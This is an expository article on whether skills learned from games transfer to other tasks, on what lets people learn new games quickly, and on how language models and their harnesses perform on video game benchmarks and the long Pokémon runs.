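If the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the other player averages −0.4, a win counts for 0.6 when the model moves first and 1.4 when it moves second. Without this correction for turn order, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on other tests fell.

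Liu and colleagues compared self-play with copying 25,000 games played by a larger model. The scores are averages over eight tests, most of them in mathematics and the rest in science and general knowledge:

| Model | Before | After copying | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
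| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The big gains are all in base models, which are trained to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, already trained to reason at length, gained 1.4.

Some of the base model's gain in mathematics after game training may come from learning to finish its reasoning and state an answer, which ordinary instruction training also teaches. Before training, the model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5%, so it probably had trouble giving a legal move in the right form. It also won 0.2% of its games at Pig Dice, a game outside the training set, while an instruction-trained model won 97.6% without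 any of this game training.

This can't be the full explanation, because copying games also teaches a model to give answers, and self-play did better on average for every model. The quality of the opponent mattered too. Training against random moves made the model collapse, and training against a fixed Gemini model helped at first but stalled once the model learned to exploit it. The number of different games mattered less, since Kuhn poker alone raised the average for Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as high as all three games did together.

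Liu and colleagues think the models carried habits of reasoning over from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for particular habits in the models' written work. Late in training, the models went through a problem case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games, but in only 28% of the mathematics solutions. It makes sense that working case by case would transfer better, since it is more widely useful. But these counts don't prove that the models learned the habit from the games, because they had also read plenty of mathematics in pretraining.

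Ashvin Nair, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, argues in Latent Space's *State of RL/Reasoning* that reinforcement learning does not generalise beyond the kinds of task in its training. The mathematics results count against a strict version of this view, but they are consistent with a milder one, that games teach a model to make better use of what it already knows. Every model in these experiments had learned mathematics from text before it played a game, whereas a network trained only on Snake could not read a geometry problem.

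### From Wikipedia to running and hopping

If games can help with mathematics, text might also help with movement. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this in simulation on a runner called HalfCheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They used decision transformers, the design that Google later trained on 41 Atari games. The target at each step is the total reward still to come, so if the rewards in a short recording are 2, 1 and 3, the targets are 6, 4 and 3.

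The researchers trained a small network for six hours to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. They then trained it further on recorded movement, with numbers for joints and motor commands in place of words. As *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, the network processed these states and actions directly, without any description in language, so knowing the word "leg" could not have helped it.

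Reid and colleagues also tried three pretrained networks: the language model GPT-2; the text half of CLIP, a model that matches captions to pictures; and ImageGPT, which predicts the next pixel in an image. On the scale below, random movement scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Starting point | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 74.7 |
| Wikipedia | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | 80.1 |
| CLIP's text network | 76.3 |
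| ImageGPT | 3.7 |

Text pretraining gave a small gain in skill and a much larger gain in training speed. Training the walker took 3 hours 14 minutes from random weights and 43 minutes from the Wikipedia network. GPT-2 took 1 hour 27 minutes, although it is more than 100 times larger than the other two. The set-up may explain part of these differences, because Reid and colleagues took the scores for random weights from an earlier paper and measured the training times with that paper's code.

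The experiments also included four Atari games. In Breakout, the network first trained on Wikipedia scored 280.3 and the one with random starting weights scored 267.5, but the Wikipedia-trained network's results varied by about 64 points between runs. The gain in Q*bert, from 15.4 to 22.3, was also smaller than the variation between runs. So the evidence that training on Wikipedia helps with Atari is weak.

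Reid and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia text could help a network learn to hop because text and movement share a natural order in time. ImageGPT, by contrast, reads a picture one row at a time, so in an image 32 pixels wide, a pixel and the one directly below it are 32 places apart in the sequence. Reid and colleagues also examined which earlier inputs each network used on one of the hopper tasks. In its last layer, GPT-2 relied heavily on the target score from the start of the sequence, which may have helped it aim for a high score. ImageGPT relied more on recent inputs in its early layers and then focused on a single state.

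When the researchers randomized the part of the network that records each item's position in the sequence, the hopper's score fell from 82.1 to 78.4. The average over the three bodies also fell more than when they left out either of two extra training objectives. This fits the idea that the network carried over a way of handling sequences but little of the articles' content. Pretraining on meaningless sequences with a similar structure could test this. If they help as much as Wikipedia does, the content of the text is irrelevant.

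The weights learned from Wikipedia were useful only as a starting point for further training. When the researchers froze the main part of the network and trained only its input and output layers, the runner's score fell from 43.3 to 26.4.

ImageGPT's result is harder to interpret. Its score of 3.7 is far below what the same kind of network reaches from random weights, which is severe negative transfer. But the score comes from one image model whose training never stabilized, and other settings might have raised it. This isn't enough to conclude that learning from images is useless for control, especially since D2E's networks learned from video and did better on robots. Their training data included actions along with the images, whereas ImageGPT was trained only on still pictures.

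### AlphaFold and the transfer of ideas

DeepMind makes a much larger claim for its work on games. Moufarek and Bolton write that the "spirit of exploration" behind its game-playing programs had a profound effect on its other systems, and that AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, "applied these foundations". AlphaFold helped solve a 50-year-old problem, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised the work.

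Moufarek and Bolton do not name a technique that AlphaFold took from games, and AlphaFold's weights did not come from a game-playing network. A Go network takes in a board of black and white stones, while AlphaFold takes in a protein's amino acid sequence. They also learned differently. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself and learning from who won. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory, so it did not need to explore to find correct answers.

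DeepMind could reuse its researchers, its computers and its experience of training large neural networks. Success at Go may also have persuaded people there that a famous scientific problem was worth attempting. These benefits may be more useful than any set of weights, but they are evidence about how a laboratory learns, and nobody can measure how much the games contributed without rerunning DeepMind's history without them. DeepMind would have transferred its method if it had retrained AlphaZero on proteins with its self-play and search intact, as it did for Go, chess and shogi.

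## Why people learn a new game faster, and what language adds

People bring far more to a new game than any of these networks do, and they often play sensibly within minutes. In 2015, Cannell and V_V disagreed about whether a person's earlier years of life should count as practice. Researchers have since tried to find out what those years contribute, mostly by changing what players can see or read. If the answer is mainly language, then the claim that language is the main human advantage holds for games too.

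People still had a large advantage in early 2026. On the 100 games of *AI GameStore* (2026), the leading language models of that February averaged less than 10% of the human baseline and took 12 to 18 times as long. Newer models may be closer to human performance. By November, the strongest ones made about 60% progress on the tasks in *Game2Player*, though these tasks come from different games.

### The first fifteen minutes

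Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (*Human Learning in Atari*, 2017) recruited 127 people online and gave each of them an Atari game they had never played. The players were told only that the game used the arrow keys and the space bar, and had at least 15 minutes to work out the rest. The researchers compared the players with an improved version of DQN. They chose two games on which people beat the fully trained network (Frostbite and Venture) and two on which the network beat people (Amidar and Stargunner).

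People did better than random play within the first minute. In all four games, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score the network reached after 115 hours. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the network's 920-hour score. In three of the games, newcomers reached the level of DeepMind's professional tester within 15 minutes. This last comparison somewhat favors the newcomers, because the researchers plotted each newcomer's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average.

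Tsividis and colleagues then looked more closely at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding birds and other dangers. They gave some players help before the first attempt and made the animals unrecognisable for others:

| Condition | Players | Average score on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 71 | 356 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 |
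| Video of another player (86 seconds) | 72 | 1,144 |
| Original instruction manual | 72 | 1,848 |

Without help, players took about five minutes to reach roughly 1,000 points, so a short video or a few pages of text saved about five minutes of practice. The manual appeared to help more than the video, but their margins of error overlap and the researchers did not test the difference. The manual readers had also answered questions to check that they understood the rules.

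Reading a game's manual helped players even though, unlike a video, it gave them no moves to copy. Tsividis and colleagues took this as a hint that players were building a mental model of the rules and planning with it.

Blurring the animals made no clear difference. The researchers had expected this, because knowing about real birds doesn't help much in a game where a bird can push a person backwards. But they left the water, ice floes and igloos sharp, so players could still recognise most of what they needed.

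### Hiding the familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, hid much more. In their game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They made several versions, most of which changed only the graphics, and gave each version to a different group of 120 people. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal.

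| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
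| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

Players had learned from the pictures what to do as well as what to avoid. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players went to the key first.

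Dubey and colleagues concluded that the most important cue is that distinct objects are worth investigating, followed by the idea that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what particular objects mean, or which surfaces can be walked on and climbed, came third, and knowing how to operate them came last. This ranking is less certain than it looks, because some versions of the game hid two cues at once. The version with decoys also used plain blocks, which alone had added 2.5 minutes and raised the time to 4.3 minutes. Subtracting that time shows that the decoys themselves added 3.4 minutes. By the same subtraction, making every platform and ladder look different added 2.9 minutes, the same as disguising the empty space. All four cues clearly matter, but the differences between them are small.

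When every visual cue about objects was hidden, players wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay to keep people playing. The true average time is therefore probably above 20 minutes.

To check whether the new graphics were simply harder to see, the researchers trained a network with a curiosity bonus on a smaller game of the same kind. The network needed about four million actions whether or not the pictures made sense. People needed about 3,000 actions with sensible pictures and 6,500 without them. Even without them, people needed about 600 times fewer actions than the network.

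Only one kind of disguise slowed the network. It took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the network's convolutional layers, which process similar-looking things in similar ways. By using these layers, the designers had in effect given the network one of the assumptions that people use.

Such assumptions can also mislead people. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

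### Objects, causes and familiar parts

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) had already proposed that people learn games like Frostbite so fast because they bring knowledge that begins to develop in infancy. By about two months, infants have some of what psychologists call intuitive physics: they expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other. Infants also expect people and animals to have goals and to pursue them efficiently. Someone watching a Frostbite expert avoid birds can therefore guess that the birds are dangerous without losing a life to find out.

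Lake and colleagues argue that people use this knowledge to build a causal model of the game, a model of what causes what, and that people also build new ideas out of familiar parts. A person who sees an unfamiliar scooter can think of it as two wheels, a platform and a post with handlebars. Likewise, when a bear first appears in a later level of Frostbite, a player can add it to their model as a new danger and keep the rest, because the game's other rules still hold.

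A causal model of a game helps a player pursue a new goal without relearning the game. Lake and colleagues suggest asking a Frostbite player to get the lowest possible score, to catch as many fish as possible, or to finish each level just before time runs out. A competent player could try any of these immediately, because the ice floes and birds work as before. DQN's estimates of future points wouldn't help it finish at the last moment, so it would have to retrain.

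Cannell objects that people come to a new game with years of relevant experience. Lake and colleagues agree, and say this is their point: people never start from scratch, so machines that learn like people shouldn't either. They take no side on how much of the starting knowledge is innate.

They consider language essential to human intelligence but give it a small place in their account because children understand objects, goals and causes before they master language, and need that understanding to learn what words mean. Language later lets children reason about things they can't see and learn faster from what others know. If this is right, a machine without the earlier abilities would get much less out of instructions than a person does.

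### EMPA: learning rules without words

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built many of these ideas into a program called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent). EMPA starts with a vocabulary for describing games. A description lists the kinds of object, how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. With ten kinds of object, the vocabulary allows more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> sets of rules.

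EMPA's task is to find the rules that best explain what it has seen. It uses Bayes' rule:

*p*(θ | *s*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*s* | θ, *a*) × *p*(θ)

θ is a possible set of rules, *s* is the sequence of situations so far and *a* is the sequence of actions. The left side is the probability of those rules given the play so far. The right side contains the probability that the rules would have produced that play and the probability of the rules beforehand. EMPA assumes that the same kind of contact always has the same effect, so if it touches a yellow block and dies, it can rule out every set of rules in which yellow blocks are harmless. The comparison network, another improved DQN, typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

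To learn more, EMPA brings about contacts it has not yet seen, even if reaching the objects takes a long plan. To win, it simulates the game using its most probable rules and searches for a good sequence of moves. The search gives credit for reaching subgoals, such as picking up a key, and for getting closer to them.

The researchers tested EMPA on 90 simple games and compared it with 300 people. Every object was a plain coloured block, with the colours shuffled between players, so that neither people nor EMPA could recognise a key or a monster. They measured learning efficiency as

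κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

For example, winning all five levels in 1,000 steps gives 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. Winning two of the five in 250,000 steps gives 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, which is about 1,600 times lower.

EMPA was between one-tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 of the 90 games. The improved DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player has to collect a key and reach an exit while avoiding monsters. People and EMPA could finish it within 500 steps, but the DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

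EMPA's success depended on how it explored and planned as well as on its vocabulary. When the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with occasional random moves, it failed on many games, about as often as the network did.

People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions. After that many actions, the networks were still moving at random. Tsividis and colleagues stress that nobody designed those networks to learn so quickly. Even the more recent agents that are designed to learn quickly get 100,000 decisions per game on the Atari 100k test.

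EMPA uses no English and the players had no instructions, so its results are good evidence that a learner can match people's speed in simple games without language. But EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of objects instead of pixels, as Schema Networks did. Its vocabulary also came from the language the games were written in, so the right rules were nearly always among the possibilities it considered. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the vocabulary fits less well.

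Later programs rely less on a fixed vocabulary. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) describes TheoryCoder, which has a language model write its account of the game as code. TheoryCoder's successor, described in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), also builds its own library of concepts to reuse in new games. In both programs, a model trained on text supplies some of what EMPA's designers wrote by hand.

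### Advice passed from player to player

Advice may save people a lot of time even if they can learn without instructions. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) measured this with ten games of the kind EMPA played. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives per game, then wrote a message for the next person, who could keep, edit or delete it before passing it on. Players earned a bonus that depended partly on how well the next person did.

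The first players in the chains won almost 20 levels on average across the ten games. Each later position in the chain added about 1.5 levels, so the eighth players won roughly ten more than the first. They also needed slightly fewer key presses per level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, and more of the later additions were general strategies.

The researchers compared the chains with people who played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain and the average solo player reached the same highest level after about the same total number of lives. An eighth player with two lives and a good message therefore did about as well as a solo player who had already used 14 lives and had two more. The advice spared newcomers mistakes that earlier players had already made.

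This may understate the value of advice, because everyone in a chain had to start from the first level, while solo players resumed from the level they had reached. But Tessler and colleagues point out that words may not have been necessary. Recordings of earlier games might also have worked, and the Frostbite video suggests they would have helped.

In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), the median number of attempts people needed fell from 4 to 2.25 when they had advice from one earlier player. Advice helped most when the rules were obscure or there were several dangers, and least in games that mainly required dexterity. It could also do harm. One player, wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, avoided them completely for the first three attempts, while others touched them about five times.

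The researchers also built a learner that resembles EMPA but can use advice. It adds one more term to Bayes' rule:

*P*(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ *P*(*E* | *T*) × *P*(*L* | *T*) × *P*(*T*)

*T* is a possible set of rules, *E* is the learner's experience and *L* is the advice. The new term, *P*(*L* | *T*), is the probability that someone who believed those rules would write that advice. The program gets this probability from a language model. Suppose the learner has not yet touched a yellow block and thinks it equally likely to be deadly or harmless. If "avoid yellow" is 20 times as likely to come from someone who believes yellow is deadly as from someone who believes it is harmless, the probability that it is deadly rises from 50% to 20/21, or about 95%.

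This learner improved with advice, as people did, and people also learned faster from advice it wrote. When the language model played by itself, it never won more than one level of any game without advice, and advice did not significantly improve its learning. The model was Llama 3.1, which is now well out of date, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. But they do show that a model can interpret advice for another learner and still be unable to use it in its own play.

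### Agents that read the manual

Instruction manuals provide a more direct test of what language can do for a machine. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, gave a program the official manual for Civilization II, a strategy game about building cities and armies. Before each move, the program simulated many games from the current position. A network estimated the value of each action from the state of the game and the manual sentence it selected as most relevant. It learned both to evaluate moves and to interpret the manual using only the scores from the simulated games. For instance, it learned to associate grassland with the words "city" and "build".

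The main test counted wins against the game's built-in opponent within 100 steps:

| Version of the program | Games won |
|---|---|
| No manual, simple method | 17.3% |
| No manual, neural network | 26.1% |
| Manual with its words in random order | 40.3% |
| Real manual | 53.7% |

Reading the manual's advice raised the program's success rate by an estimated 13 percentage points. The total gain was larger, from 26.1% without the manual to 53.7% with it, but a scrambled manual produced about half of that gain. The scrambled version had the same words but no readable advice, so some of the improvement probably came from the larger network needed to process any text.

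Reading the manual helped mainly at the start of a game. When the researchers took it away after 50 steps, the program still won 53.3% of its games. They explain that the manual is for first-time players and contains little advice about later stages.

Later researchers tested whether reading could help an agent with rules it had never seen. In *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019), a program generates new rules along with a document describing them, so an agent can't succeed by memorising old rules. Zhong and colleagues' agent learned to use the documents and coped with new rules. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that worked out from rewards alone which words referred to which things on the screen. It still had trouble telling things apart by subtle differences in how they moved.

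Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) object in *Read and Reap the Rewards* that such agents learn to read only a narrow kind of text. The *RTFM* agent needed 200 million training samples, its training documents were built from the same templates as the test documents, and it did worse when the playing area grew from 6 by 6 squares to 10 by 10.

Wu and colleagues used real Atari manuals instead. One language model finds the relevant passages, and another answers questions such as whether the player should hit a ghost to win. During training, the agent gets 5 extra points for touching things the manual recommends and loses 5 for touching things it warns against.

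The extra rewards from the manual helped most when the researchers withheld the score until the end of the game. With the manual, Agent57's score then rose from 2 to 38 in Breakout and from −23 to 0 in tennis, where every agent without the manual scored −23. When the score arrived during play as usual, the manual sped up training but did not improve the final result. The extra rewards therefore mostly replaced information that the agent could also get from the score.

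The language models could read the manuals well enough, but the system had trouble finding the objects on the screen. In Skiing, it sometimes treated the skier and a tree as one object or missed a flag, so it gave the wrong reward or none. For the other three games, the researchers avoided this problem by taking the objects' positions from the console's memory.

### How much of the advantage needs words?

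In the Frostbite experiment, a manual or a video helped people about as much as five minutes of practice. People who had neither still needed only minutes to overtake a network with 115 hours of play, so instructions can't explain their lead.

Language could have helped the players less directly. They may have reasoned in words about what the birds were doing, and much of what adults know about keys and ladders comes from other people. None of these experiments removed that kind of help. Researchers could test the role of inner speech by asking players to repeat numbers aloud while learning a game. For now, the evidence against a large role for language is indirect. Infants show some grasp of objects and similarity, the top two cues in Dubey and colleagues' ranking, well before they can talk, and EMPA, which uses no English, learns about as fast as people do.

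Language probably helps more in longer games. People can learn all the games in the human experiments fairly quickly, which limits how much time advice can save. In a game like EVE Online, where plans last for months, a newcomer might never discover alone what other players have worked out together over 20 years. The same is true of much work outside games.

In short games, most of people's advantage seems to come from expecting the screen to contain objects that behave consistently. Using advice also requires this knowledge, since a player that can't tell which part of the screen is a ghost can't act on a warning about ghosts.

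## Language models as players of video games

Language models are trained on far more advice about games than any person has read, including guides, manuals and long arguments about strategy. Since early 2025, people have tested how well these models play, usually with no extra training. The early results were poor, and later ones are much better. Both the models and the software that connects them to the games have improved, and many reported results don't separate the effects of the two.

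### From screenshot to button press

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot press a button, and it keeps no record of the game between requests. The software around the model, called the *harness*, feeds it observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately simple harness for 20 Atari games. On each turn, the harness sends the model an explanation of the game and its controls, some history and the current frame. The game pauses while the model writes a short thought and a list of one to ten actions, such as "left, left, fire". The harness then carries out each action for a tenth of a second and adds the new frames to the history, with a line of text if the player scored or lost a life.

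The model's weights stay fixed during play, so any learning happens in context, and the designer of the harness decides how much context there is. By default, AtariBench keeps the last three turns and the last three in which the model gained points, lost points or lost a life. These take up about 5,000 tokens, the fragments of words and images that a model processes.

The best language models clearly beat random play. But Fu and colleagues had specialist agents for 16 of the games, each trained by reinforcement learning on a single game, and these came first in 14. The study appeared in November 2026, when the newest models it tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) already had stronger successors.

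### Reading the screen

To find out where the models went wrong, Fu and colleagues asked them multiple-choice questions about short sequences of frames. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | What is on the screen | How things are moving | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 88 | 51 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 100 | 69 | 82 |
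| GPT-5.4, low effort | 91 | 74 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low effort | 61 | 65 | 65 |

No model scored above 74% on the 20 motion questions, even with timestamps on the frames. With so few questions, small differences between models mean little. Setting the models to reason for longer raised Claude's overall score but lowered those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

A model needs earlier frames to see which way a car is going, but those frames can also mislead it about where the car is now. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 described a blue car as being to the chicken's right, as earlier frames in the same input showed, when the car had already passed to the left. Fu and colleagues took a set of errors about position and asked the models again. The errors persisted in 39% of cases with the full history and in 11% with only the current frame.

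*Lmgame-Bench* (Hu et al., 2026) found similar weaknesses in 13 models, which had trouble reading a game's state from an image and reasoning about space, time and long histories.

### Taking the picture away

Language models also struggle when a game is presented as text, so misread images are not the whole problem. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 118 simple arcade games from the General Video Game AI framework, with each scene drawn as a grid of characters. The models made basic mistakes about where things were and how to reach them. Julian Togelius, one of the researchers, said of language models after updating an older game benchmark for them: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them" (NYU Tandon, *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, March 2026).

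A grid of characters is still an awkward way to show a map to a language model. The model reads the grid row by row, as ImageGPT reads pixels, so a wall directly below the player is far from the player in the sequence. Zork, a text adventure from 1977, avoids this problem by describing each room in sentences, and the player types commands in reply. The chatbots in *Playing With AI* (2026) failed at Zork too. The study didn't compare them with human players, which matters because Zork's puzzles are obscure.

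*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) isolates reasoning further by removing the need to read a screen or act against a clock. It gives four models the rules of games in a formal language and tests whether they can simulate play forward, for example by working out the position that follows from a series of moves. Every step has to be exact, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time.

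Language models are good at writing programs, and a program applies a game's rules consistently. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2026), a model translates a game's written rules and some sample play into code that computes the legal moves and their results. A conventional search program then uses the code to look ahead. This method did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented. So a model may be able to state a game's rules precisely but still apply them unreliably when it has to reason through each move in words.

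Training on a game helps a language model play it, but the gains may not extend to larger levels with a different layout. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with nine billion weights on Pac-Man mazes written as text. At first, it never cleared a maze at the hardest difficulty used in training. After reinforcement learning, it cleared the maze in up to 81% of attempts on eight unseen mazes of that difficulty. Two versions of the trained model, which had succeeded in 80% and 64% of attempts at that difficulty, cleared none of 96 attempts on larger mazes with a different layout and 192 pellets instead of 118. The Procgen agents also handled new levels well after enough training, but those levels came from the same generator as the training levels.

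### Two minutes of a hundred games

*AI GameStore*, from February 2026, tests a much wider range of games. The researchers took popular titles from the charts of Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games, and had Claude write simplified browser versions. People played them and asked for fixes until the games worked. Since the versions were new, no model could have memorised them, though a model might well have been trained on text about the originals.

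Each of 106 people played ten games for two minutes each. For the models, the harness paused the game every second so that the model could choose the next second's actions in five slices, and it provided a scratchpad for notes. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, calculated by raising any score below 1% to 1%, multiplying the 100 scores together and taking the hundredth root. Very low scores reduce a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average. For example, a model that scored zero on 35 games and 25% of the human score on the other 65 would have an ordinary average of about 16% but a geometric mean of about 8%.

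According to *AI GameStore*, models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games. On most of the others they reached 10–30% of the human score, and on a few easy ones they beat the median person. They had the most trouble with games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. Slow reactions were probably not the main cause, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games that need little coordination.

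VideoGameBench (Alex Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on commercial games, which they see through raw screenshots and control with button presses. The best models completed 0.48% of these games when play didn't pause for their responses, according to qingze's *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*. On Pokémon Crystal, they scored between 0 and 0.9%. Pokémon games mostly pause until the player acts, so slow responses explain little of that failure.

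### When the game doesn't wait

Many games keep moving while a model responds, and tests from autumn 2026 measure how much this hurts newer models' performance. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol takes about 19 seconds per response. The last control stays pressed during that time, so Mario may run into an enemy before the model responds. The study compares it with Jev, a faster model that selects an action without writing text. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of six types of game when the games paused, but when they didn't, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

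*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 game tasks and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes. In real time, people succeeded at 72.0% of the game tasks and the best AI agent at 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52.2% and people at only 7.3%, probably because people needed more time to read unfamiliar instructions.

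Some of the delay depends on how fast a company's servers are, so Tang and colleagues also ran a version in which time depends only on how much the model writes:

delay in seconds = tokens written / 64

Under the artificial clock, a model that writes 320 tokens before acting acts five seconds late, whatever computer it runs on. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of all tasks with the clock paused, 30% with the artificial clock and 14% in real time. Faster servers might therefore recover part of the loss, but the model would also need to write less before acting. Speed alone isn't enough either, since Jev responded in under a second and completed only 8% of the tasks on all three of its attempts, while GPT-6 Astra completed 36%. Comparing the agents with people on the games is also somewhat unfair to the agents, which received only one frame per second.

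A harness can avoid much of the delay by letting the model act less often. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lets the model press a button, send a fixed list of presses or write a short program that plays for up to two minutes. The harness returns control to the model when the program finishes or requests help, or when the screen changes abruptly. In the shooting game Praxis Fighter X, GPT-6.1 Sol lost three times and then wrote a program that found its ship by the blue pixels and nearby bullets by the red ones. The program fired continuously and moved away from bullets, acting about every 0.4 seconds, while the model itself typically took about six seconds to make a decision. The program won 86 seconds into the session.

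Zhao and colleagues compared AutoPILOT with VISTA, an earlier harness that carries out one action per decision. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's success rates with each:

| Games | Harness | Game paused | Game running |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFK-Bench (120 browser games) | VISTA | 56.1% | 38.3% |
| AFK-Bench (120 browser games) | AutoPILOT | 73.1% | 68.6% |
| GameWorld (34 browser games) | VISTA | 84.1% | 42.9% |
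| GameWorld (34 browser games) | AutoPILOT | 82.9% | 80.0% |

On the 40 AFK-Bench games where an idle player soon loses, real-time success rose from 16.7% with the VISTA harness to 62.5% with AutoPILOT. Both used the same model, so a score from a live game may depend as much on the harness as on the model. Other differences between the harnesses may have contributed. Both allowed 100 decisions per game, which limited VISTA to 100 actions, while AutoPILOT's programs could send up to 2,000. AutoPILOT's instructions also included some tips on play.

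### Remembering over hours: the Pokémon runs

The simplest way to give a model memory is to keep everything in its input. When Fu and colleagues tried this, 30 seconds of Atari could take more than 100,000 tokens. At that rate, an hour would take 12 million. The extra history usually didn't help. In the later part of its Breakout runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to do nothing on 49% of its turns with the full history, and on less than 1% with a short one. In a long game, the harness has to drop most of the history, some of which the model may need later.

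Pokémon Red and Blue, role-playing games from 1996, became the best-known test of this. The player explores towns and mazes, trains a team of creatures, wins badges from gym leaders and finally beats a champion, which takes a person tens of hours. David Hershey of Anthropic, which makes Claude, started a live stream of Claude playing Red in February 2025. Hershey says in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to see how Claude handled very long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the third badge, according to michaelyliu6's *Claude Plays Pokemon*.

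Independent developers soon set up similar streams for Google's and OpenAI's models, according to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025. AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* (2026) points out that it played far more slowly than a person, repeated strange mistakes and relied on custom software. In early 2026, HK01's *小孩輕鬆通關AI竟卡關Pokémon四天？* reported that GPT and Gemini models had finished a first-generation Pokémon game but Claude had not. Claude Opus 4.5 had spent four days circling one gym because it did not realise it had to cut down a tree.

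*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*, a forum post, reports that the other streams' harnesses gave their models much more help, and it therefore treats Claude's stream as the best guide to progress in the models themselves. Because of this difference in help, the comparison did not show that Claude was the weakest model. Claude finished *Pokemon Red* after more than a year of attempts with successive models, according to *On getting unstuck*.

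Later in 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. It had no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory, whereas earlier Claude models had needed a complex harness. The result is a large advance on VideoGameBench's results for Pokémon Crystal a year earlier. But qingze, a hobbyist who tried to repeat the run, pointed out that Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the number of attempts.

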